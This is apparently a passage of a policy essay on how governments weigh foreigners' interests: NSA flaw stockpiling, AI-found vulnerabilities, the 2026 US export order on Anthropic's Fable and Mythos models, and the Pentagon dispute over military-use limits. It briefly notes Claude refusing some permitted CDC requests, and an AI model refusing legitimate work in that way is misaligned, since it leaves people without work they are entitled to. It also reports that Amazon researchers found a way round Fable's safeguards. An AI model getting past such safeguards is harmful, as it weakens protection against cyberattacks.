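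The NSA has long said that it discloses more than 90% of the flaws it finds. ASIS International quotes the figure as 91% of flaws in products "made or used in the United States", which excludes flaws in software that only foreigners make and use. The remaining 9% includes flaws that the government kept secret and flaws that the maker fixed before the review finished. The figure also does not show how long the NSA waited before disclosing a flaw. EternalBlue might count as disclosed, since the agency eventually told Microsoft.

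### Indifference or a bad guess?

The NSA may have kept EternalBlue because it gave no weight to foreigners' losses, or because it underestimated the chance of a leak. Schneier notes that American national security systems and critical infrastructure ran the same vulnerable software. Even an agency that cared only about Americans would have had good reason to tell Microsoft about the flaw early if it expected the tool to leak.

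The decision rule shows how much each explanation matters. Keeping a flaw is worthwhile if its intelligence value exceeds p(D + fF), where p is now the chance of a damaging leak. Suppose a leak would cause $14 billion of damage, roughly the combined estimates for WannaCry and NotPetya, and that $2 billion of it would fall on Americans. At $10 million a life, the tool would have to save at least this many lives to be worth keeping:

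| Chance of a damaging leak | Counting only Americans' losses | Counting everyone's losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 lives | 14 lives |
| 50% | 100 lives | 700 lives |

Counting foreigners makes the test seven times stricter, while raising the chance of a leak from 1% to 50% makes it 50 times stricter. If EternalBlue saved 50 lives, an agency that expected a 1% chance of a leak would keep it even if it counted everyone equally, and one that expected a 50% chance would give it up even if it ignored foreigners. Underestimating the chance of a leak is therefore enough to explain the NSA's decision to keep EternalBlue, so we can't tell from this case how much the agency cared about people abroad.

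The NSA knew that a leak was possible, and The Washington Post reported that the agency worried about others using the flaw. The Shadow Brokers first advertised stolen NSA tools in August 2016, seven months before Microsoft's patch, though it isn't publicly known when the NSA realised that EternalBlue was among them. A flaw that endangered only foreigners would better test whether the agency was indifferent to harm abroad, but the NSA's 91% disclosure rate doesn't cover such flaws.

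Ledgett defends keeping some flaws secret, arguing that hacking tools protect American and allied troops, reveal threats to Americans overseas and disrupt terrorist plots. He says giving the tools up "would cost lives" and doubts that other countries would follow the American example. He may well be right, but he doesn't say how many lives the tools have saved or what EternalBlue contributed. The Post's report that EternalBlue was very useful supports him, but a tool can provide useful intelligence without saving lives.

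Ledgett also argues that the attackers would have used other flaws if they hadn't had these, and that NotPetya did most of its damage with stolen passwords. NotPetya used EternalBlue to enter unpatched computers, then collected passwords that let it into patched ones. Crosignani and colleagues, however, think it could not have spread so easily without the NSA's tool. If EternalBlue accounted for only half of the $14 billion, every number in the table falls by half.

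Spy agencies keep a flaw secret so that some foreign computers stay insecure. An agency gives negative weight to the security of a terrorist's laptop, but it may give zero or positive weight to the security of a hospital's computers in Leeds. Both run Windows, and Microsoft cannot patch one without patching the other. For the same reason, disclosing a flaw to protect Americans also protects foreigners, because the patch is available to everyone.

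### When AI finds thousands of flaws

The process deals with small numbers of flaws. According to the first figures the government released, it disclosed 39 in 2023, ten of which it had considered in earlier years. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

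Anthropic chose not to release the model to the public at that point. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to organisations that could use the model to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. The named partners, all with headquarters in the United States, were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations received access, but Anthropic did not name them at the launch, so it was unclear how many were foreign. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model's hacking abilities, which is different from using it to protect British hospitals.

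Foreign defenders still benefited, because Anthropic reported flaws to whoever maintained the software. OpenBSD is based in Canada, and people worldwide use Apple's and Microsoft's patches. But a foreign bank outside the programme could not search its own systems with the model, as JPMorgan could.

This follows coordinated disclosure, the usual practice among security researchers, in which the finder tells the maker privately, often allows about 90 days for a fix, and then publishes the details. The practice doesn't settle who else should be told early, and companies tend to favour their business partners. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2018 that Intel had told some customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, about serious flaws in its chips before it told the US government.

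Governments want to be the first to hear about software flaws. Since 2021 China has required makers of technology products to report flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business. The company had found a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the software without promptly telling the ministry.

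### What a government owner would have to decide

A private AI company that finds a software flaw can usually tell the software's maker and wait for a patch. It has no spies who want to use the flaw, although it could sell the flaw or its government could press it to keep quiet. A government that owned the model would have to decide, for each flaw, whether to tell the maker.

If a model found thousands of flaws, even a generous disclosure policy would leave the government with a large stockpile. If the model found 5,000 in a year and the government kept 9%, the government would have 450. If each had a 1% chance of leaking per year, four or five would leak each year on average. At the same rate, a stockpile of four flaws would have one leak about every 25 years. But one thief might take the whole collection, as the Shadow Brokers took several tools together, so leaks could be rarer but much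 worse.

Flaws may also stay secret for less time. The research organisation RAND estimated in 2017 that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a stockpile within a year. At that rate, a flaw has a 75% chance of staying secret for five years. If rivals' models raised the rate to 30%, the chance would fall to 17%. Keeping flaws would then be less attractive, because attackers would find them sooner and the tools that rely on them would stop working sooner. But an agency might use its flaws faster instead of disclosing them.

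A government would also have to decide whether to help its rivals by reporting security flaws in their products. If an American model finds a flaw in a Chinese company's router, a private laboratory can report it like any other flaw. If a US government laboratory reported it, the government would lose a way into Chinese networks, but if the laboratory kept quiet, every other owner of that router would remain exposed, including any in the United States.

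A government might reasonably want its own power companies to install a patch before anyone else hears of the flaw. But this could make foreign power companies less safe than if everyone had received the patch on the same day, because attackers can study a patch to work out what it fixes and then attack those who don't have it yet. The US government can influence who gets a head start without owning an AI laboratory, as it did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

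## The 2026 US order that barred foreigners from two Claude models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Because Americans could still use the models, the order appears to have given foreigners' interests no weight. But officials may have chosen nationality as the criterion only because export law uses it, or they may have wanted to punish Anthropic.

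### From June 12 to July 1

Anthropic had released both models on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against hacking and was released to the public. Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and had approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

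Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. This included the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone that night, including Americans.

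On June 26 Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos again, and the permission covered foreign staff at those institutions and at Anthropic. Semafor first reported the decision in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On June 30 the government lifted the controls entirely, and Fable returned on July 1.

| Dates | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
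|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | The public, in the US and abroad | A small number of partners |
| June 12 to 26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 to 30 | No customers | More than 100 US institutions, including their foreign staff |
| From July 1 | The public, in the US and abroad | US organisations, with talks about adding foreign ones |

### Treating access as an export

Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Under the "deemed export" rule, sharing such knowledge with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. If a Californian chip company shows a controlled design to an Indian engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to India.

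The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Officials had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first time they had enforced export controls on access to an AI model, as Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

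The order fitted the law badly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the main regulation cited in the letter covers military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, whereas the order applied to foreigners from everywhere. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls this unprecedented. The legal definition of a foreign person excludes permanent residents, so the ban applied to a British citizen in London but not to a Chinese citizen with a green card.

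It is also doubtful that using Fable counts as an export. Users send questions over the internet and get answers back, but never receive the model. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it had none. The government could reply that a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. No court settled the matter. A legal software company with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but dropped the case once it could use Fable again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

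Nobody involved in the order was responsible for representing foreigners' interests. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not have to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, and the State Department at least has a vote when officials decide whether to keep a software flaw secret.

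### The argument over the safety flaw

The order followed a warning from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the flaw could help make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

Anthropic called the flaw narrow and its results minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried, including older and weaker ones, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. The models it tried included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If Anthropic is right, closing the flaw kept nothing from Chinese military intelligence, because China already had a model that could do the same.

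The government had a better argument: somebody might find a worse flaw later. Anthropic itself thinks people will probably find ways past a model's safeguards across a wide range of hacking tasks, and behind its safeguards, Fable is the same model as Mythos. The company says Mythos can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. But this argument applies to every powerful model that relies on safeguards, so it doesn't explain why only Anthropic had to act, or why it had to do so that evening.

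Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the filter removed a serious danger or a trivial one, because the government never published its evidence. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked for that evidence in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether officials had judged other companies' models by the same standard.

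### Whose losses officials considered

In his letter, Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. In the decision rule, this risk falls partly under D (harm at home), because those services might attack Americans, and partly under R (the value of staying ahead of a rival). None of the reasons officials gave publicly concerned foreign users or the foreign organisations that were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems.

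That silence does not prove that f, the weight given to foreigners, was low, because a government that cared about foreigners might have withdrawn Fable too. Suppose that misuse of the model could cause an attack as bad as WannaCry and NotPetya together, with $2 billion of damage in the United States and $12 billion elsewhere, and that losing the models for 18 days costs American users $100 million and foreign users $400 million. A government that counts only Americans should withdraw the models if this cuts the chance of the attack by more than 5 percentage points. For a government that counts everyone, the threshold is lower, at about 3.6 points, because foreigners would bear a larger share of the damage from the attack than of the loss from withdrawal.

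The rivalry gain matters more in this example than the foreign weight. If officials value keeping the model away from China at just $50 million, the first government's threshold falls from 5 points to 2.5. If Anthropic was right about the flaw, withdrawing the models hardly changed the chance of an attack, so the order harmed both Americans and foreigners with almost no benefit.

The limits of export law also explain much of the June 12 order. The law gives the Commerce Department no power over an American who uses an American model in the United States. By Sacks's account, officials wanted Fable fixed or off the market, and a ban on foreigners was the closest legal option to a recall. The ban had the effect of a recall within hours because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, though it is unclear whether officials knew that beforehand.

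Export law did not force the department to ban all foreigners, however. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the usual practice, in which a letter restricts dealings with particular buyers. A Russian spy could easily get round a ban limited to China and Russia by opening an account in Canada, or a ban on all foreigners by pretending to be American. If the department was worried about such evasion, only a complete withdrawal would have dealt with it.

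### The better test came on June 26

Two weeks later the department chose which individual organisations could use Mythos. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all of them were American. The department could have included a Japanese bank or a British hospital group. The approved organisations' foreign employees could use the model too, so officials were giving American organisations the protection first rather than treating every foreigner as a likely spy.

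In a choice like this, the foreign weight can decide the outcome. Suppose that Mythos would save a foreign bank and its customers $10 million by finding flaws in its systems, and that Americans would gain $500,000 because some of the same flaws affect them. Giving the bank access would also add a 1 in 2,000 chance of the $14 billion attack, which is an expected loss of $1 million to Americans and $6 million to everyone else. On balance, Americans would lose $500,000 and everyone else would gain $4 million, so a government with a foreign weight of zero will refuse access and one with a weight above 0.125 will grant it.

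The June 26 list is therefore the best evidence that officials gave foreigners little weight, but it is not conclusive. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that his department had assessed "diversion risks". Foreign organisations may also take longer to check. Semafor reports that officials were worried about links between China and one partner, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company. But slow checks would not explain everything, because Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before its release, and officials can't have needed long to identify it.

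The all-American list was also in force for only four days before the government lifted the controls. At that point, Anthropic was still working with officials on access for its foreign partners.

### Was it revenge?

Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, celebrated the export order, writing that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. If officials wanted to hurt Anthropic, foreign users were not the target, and the order is weak evidence of how much officials counted those users' losses.

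But the warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and a government bent on revenge would probably not have approved Fable's release or lifted the order within three weeks. Officials also restricted a competitor. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government (OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026)). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that there were about 20. Congress had complained about unequal treatment a week earlier, so the request may have been partly a response to that complaint. It was also much gentler than the order against Anthropic, because OpenAI did not have to withdraw a model from anyone.

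Hostility may explain why Anthropic got an immediate order with a threat of prosecution while OpenAI got a request, but it doesn't explain why officials worried about powerful hacking models. The GPT-5.6 release excluded nearly all Americans as well as nearly all foreigners, which suggests that officials worried about what the models could do, not only about users' nationality.

### A voluntary system with a threat behind it

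Ten days before the order, President Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set up a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to qualify, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. The government helps the developer choose which partners get the model early.

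The executive order is explicitly meant to protect Americans. It promises an "America First cybersecurity effort" and help for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It does not mention foreign hospitals or banks, though some would still benefit from the clearinghouse it sets up to distribute patches for software flaws.

The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing, but the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic made that hard to believe. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary path. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that officials cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on July 8 and finished the framework in August without publishing it.

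The think tank, which is critical of the administration, worries that a secret list of trusted partners could include the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic one. There is no evidence that this has happened. But if officials can secretly choose which Americans get the strongest models first, the home weight h could differ from one American to another.

### Allies and customers abroad

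The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos. Anthropic offered it in early June, and the EU lost it days later. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country which depends on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes him and points out that the ban made Anthropic cut off US allies just a week after the president had told agencies to make sure that no company could switch off an AI system that American forces depend on.

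Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, thinks the ban also made Americans less safe. Foreign AI safety institutes help find out what models can do, and the United States would need their cooperation in a worldwide crisis, such as a financial crash caused by AI. More than 100 security experts argued similarly in an open letter that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" (Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*). These arguments are about D, so even a government that gave no weight to foreigners should have listened to them.

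American companies worried about losing foreign customers. Since 2025 the government has run a programme to sell American AI to friendly countries. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, an unnamed industry source says that foreign customers will find it harder to commit to American models if Washington might turn them off. Dean Ball, once an AI adviser to the administration, said the ban showed that the export strategy no longer mattered to the people making decisions. A lobbyist interviewed for the same article thought the ban might be a one-off. Nobody has published figures on how many customers left, and two and a half weeks may be too short for many to switch.

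Rivalry with China therefore gave officials a reason to impose the ban and another to end it. They wanted to keep the models from Chinese spies, but they also wanted the rest of the world to use American AI. When Lutnick announced Fable's return, which restored access for foreign customers, he cited a benefit to the United States, saying that the work with Anthropic would "strengthen America's leadership in AI" (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

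### China draws the line elsewhere

In July 2026, a few weeks after the American ban ended, the Financial Times reported that China was consulting Chinese companies about tighter export controls on AI (TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026)). On October 16, China published a draft that would add 40 technologies to its export control list, 23 of them in AI. The strictest part would ban the export of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve national defence, central government work or important information networks (Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026)).

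The Chinese draft covers companies that install restricted models overseas, but not foreigners who use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send the model questions over the internet (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). Foreigners mostly used Fable remotely, so the American order stopped a kind of use that the Chinese draft would not have restricted.

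China would keep the technology at home and go on selling access to it, which suits a country whose AI companies want foreign customers. This does not mean that it gives foreigners more weight. The commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The outright ban covers technologies whose loss would hurt the Chinese state. Both governments started from their own security, but China proposed a published list for all its companies, while the United States sent a private letter to one company.

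### Command without ownership

The US government owned no part of Anthropic when it decided who could use the company's models. It can do so again, since Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements (Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*). A government evidently does not need to nationalize an AI company to put its own citizens first or to stop a release it considers unsafe.

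Anthropic, rather than the government, lost sales while its models were offline. Bearing so little of the cost of a shutdown makes it easy for a government to be cautious, but also to act on weak evidence. If the government had owned the models, it would have lost the revenue itself, and it might have hesitated to withdraw them even for a serious flaw. The Atomic Energy Commission was in a similar position when it both ran the nuclear tests and judged whether they were safe, and it kept testing.

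Private ownership also gave foreigners an ally. Anthropic objected publicly within hours, and it had a commercial reason to want its foreign customers back. The director of a government laboratory would have worked for the officials who gave the order, and people abroad might never have heard what they had lost. To end the ban, Anthropic also had to build the new filter, promise the government earlier access to its most powerful models, and set aside computing power for government testing.

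The order controlled who could use two finished models but left Anthropic free to train the next one. As Chatham House points out, restrictions just before release do not slow the development of more powerful AI. This matters most for loss of control, because a dangerous system could cause harm inside the company before any customer used it. To prevent that, a government would need power over training, which it could get by owning the laboratory or passing a law.

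## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use

Three months before the export order, the US government punished Anthropic for limiting what the military could do with Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human involved. The dispute gives some idea of what would change if a government, rather than a company, set the limits on military AI.

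### From a contract to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The contracts, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, called for prototypes in areas from logistics to military intelligence and "warfighting" (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

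The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's terms for the military already allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop its remaining restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

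On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either label the company a supply-chain risk or force it to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

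Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic received formal notices on March 4. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

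The Pentagon had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Early decision | March 26: the judge blocked the designation | April 8: the judges left the designation in force |
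| Main ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by 2 to 1 |
| Next step | The government said it would appeal | On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

The two laws define the risk differently. Section 3252 covers an "adversary" who may sabotage a military system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the appeals court read the 2018 law to cover anyone who manipulates a product in a way that denies its function, even with good motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deception and subversion, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

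The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin concluded that the government was retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. The appeals court concluded that the government had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. The appeal was still undecided on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear it.

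Neither court questioned the Pentagon's right to choose its suppliers. Even if Anthropic wins on every claim, the military can keep insisting on "all lawful uses" and buy its AI from another company.

### Whose safety Anthropic had in mind

Anthropic's limit on surveillance depends on nationality. Amodei objects to mass domestic surveillance but supports the use of AI for "lawful foreign intelligence". He notes that American agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could combine these records into a picture of anyone's life. Anthropic's two exceptions would not stop an agency from doing the same to a Kenyan.

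A government that watches its own voters can intimidate its opponents and stay in power, whereas the American government has no police in Kenya. This is a reason to give foreigners' privacy less weight than citizens' privacy, but not to ignore it, since the United States can still share what it learns with the Kenyan police.

A private owner can evidently share a government's priorities, since Anthropic had also adopted a version of the government's aim of gaining an advantage over rival states. Amodei writes that the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and that he believes in using AI to "defeat our autocratic adversaries".

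The objection to autonomous weapons gives foreigners more protection. Amodei says that frontier models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets on their own, and that Anthropic will not supply a product that endangers "America's warfighters and civilians". It is unclear whether he means only American civilians. But the United States mostly fights abroad, so an autonomous weapon that mistakes a taxi for a military truck will usually kill foreigners. A ban on these weapons therefore protects foreigners, whether or not that is its purpose.

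A government's own calculation might not protect foreign civilians. Suppose autonomous vehicles would save the lives of 20 American soldiers in a campaign, but would mistakenly kill 100 more foreign civilians than soldiers would. A government that counts its soldiers' lives in full will use the vehicles if it gives foreign lives a weight below 0.2. It would have good reason to fix faults that made the vehicles fire on its own troops, but less reason to fix faults that killed foreign civilians.

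Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons is not permanent. He accepts that they may prove critical to national defence, and says that he offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable but that it did not accept.

### The Pentagon's case

Trump accused Anthropic of putting "AMERICAN LIVES at risk", and Hegseth wrote that its terms would never outweigh the lives of American troops. Neither mentioned foreigners, which is unsurprising in a message to the American public about its own army.

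The underlying argument is good. Americans can elect and remove the president, who commands the military, but they have no such power over Amodei. Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do. If a supplier adds its own restrictions, unelected people are limiting a power that voters gave to someone else. Missile manufacturers, by comparison, do not approve the military's targets. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a company supplying a critical system while keeping control over its lawful uses.

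The Pentagon had also made itself dependent on Anthropic. Michael called it a mistake that the military had been "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In a court declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander under missile attack might not have time for that call. Anthropic could also add restrictions later, and the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios, 2026, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*).

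Michael's more serious accusation was that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. According to news reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, it had raised concerns with Palantir, a military software company, about its technology's role in the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took this as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. But Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to its technology being used in the raid, and Lin's order found that the company cannot see, change or switch off a model once it is running on the military's systems.

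The appeals court answered that Anthropic trains every new version, and that the military cannot keep using old ones forever. That is true, and in 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic had to arrange a fix. The military, however, tests each new model before using it, and would probably discover a new pattern of refusals, though it might miss a rare one.

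The limits do not seem to have hindered military operations so far. Amodei said that, to his knowledge, they had not held up the military's use of Claude. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was about the future, when models may be reliable enough to control weapons and other officials may want to watch Americans.

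### What the law would still forbid

A government that owned its AI would have no supplier to set limits, but it would still have to obey the law. American law protects people in the United States far better than it protects foreigners abroad. The Constitution's Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and covers most people in the country, whatever their nationality. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that it did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican man's homes in Mexico without a warrant.

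Surveillance law makes a similar distinction between Americans and foreigners. An article by Elly Rostoum for CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, describes Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government compel telecoms companies to help it target foreigners outside the United States. Agencies do not need a warrant for each target, and they had nearly 270,000 targets in 2023. They may not use Section 702 to target Americans, but they collect messages between Americans and these targets. The FBI has searched those messages for information about Americans, so Rostoum is too generous in saying that agencies do not analyse them.

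Some foreigners have gained protection by having something to bargain with. In 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement that let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States, because American surveillance law did not protect Europeans well enough. American companies needed the data. In 2022 President Biden ordered agencies to consider people's privacy regardless of nationality, and created a special court to hear complaints from people in qualifying countries, which included the EU's members but not Kenya. This fits Kotchen's argument about reciprocity. The protection is fragile because a later president can revoke the order.

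AI makes weak legal protection matter more. Rostoum points out that agencies have had to concentrate on important targets because skilled linguists are scarce, and that AI removes this limit. If a linguist's time costs $20 per phone call, an agency that gives no weight to foreigners' privacy will still listen only to calls it expects to be worth more than $20. If AI cuts the cost to one cent, the agency has reason to listen to almost every call.

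Even Americans cannot rely entirely on the word "lawful", because officials may interpret the law in secret. From 2006 the NSA collected the phone records of millions of Americans with the approval of a court that meets in secret. The public learned of this from a leak in 2013, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it. Until that ruling, a contract for "all lawful uses" would in practice have covered the programme.

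The law of armed conflict protects foreigners much more than surveillance law does. It forbids attacks on civilians, and also attacks on military targets if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Both rules apply regardless of the civilians' nationality. In terms of the decision rule, the law therefore requires a government to give harm to foreigners a weight above zero. But it doesn't specify how many civilian deaths a given military gain can justify, and commanders make the first judgment.

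Enforcement is weaker than the rules. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military mistook an aid worker for a terrorist. The Pentagon admitted the mistake but disciplined no one. American courts seldom hear claims from foreigners hurt in combat, and the victims' families can't vote in American elections.

No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. A fully autonomous weapon could therefore be a lawful use of AI if it distinguished soldiers from civilians well enough.

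### How quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude

Nationalization would probably add little military use at first, because the military already uses private companies' most capable models. Anthropic's refusal did not change this. Michael told reporters that by September 10, six months after the designation, about 90% of the military's classified work had moved from Claude to other companies' models. Work on Maven, a military system that helps identify targets in imagery and other data, had moved months earlier. Vincent quotes Michael saying that troops preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

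One supplier's refusal has little effect when the customer can buy from others. If each of four companies had a 50% chance of refusing a use, and they decided independently, all four would refuse only about 6% of the time. Real companies do not decide independently. They compete for the same contracts, which makes a united refusal less likely, but their employees often share the same worries. Employees of OpenAI and Google, for example, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the court record in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

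OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work shortly after Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic. In a statement that the Business and Human Rights Centre reposted, OpenAI (2026) listed three uses it would not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two are close to Anthropic's exceptions, and the limit on surveillance again protects people at home.

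OpenAI argued that its limits were easier to enforce. *Our agreement with the Department of War* says the military may use OpenAI's models only through the cloud, with the company's own safety systems in place and its staff involved. A model that runs only in a data centre is hard to build into a drone that has to work without a connection. Anthropic could rely only on its contract, because it had no technical way to stop a forbidden use and could not see what the military was doing with Claude.

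Others doubted that OpenAI's terms were as strict as they sounded. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the claim about surveillance "misleading at best". Within days OpenAI revised the wording to rule out domestic surveillance more clearly, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that the new wording about "intentional" surveillance was still a "get out of jail free card", because an agency could say it had collected Americans' data by accident.

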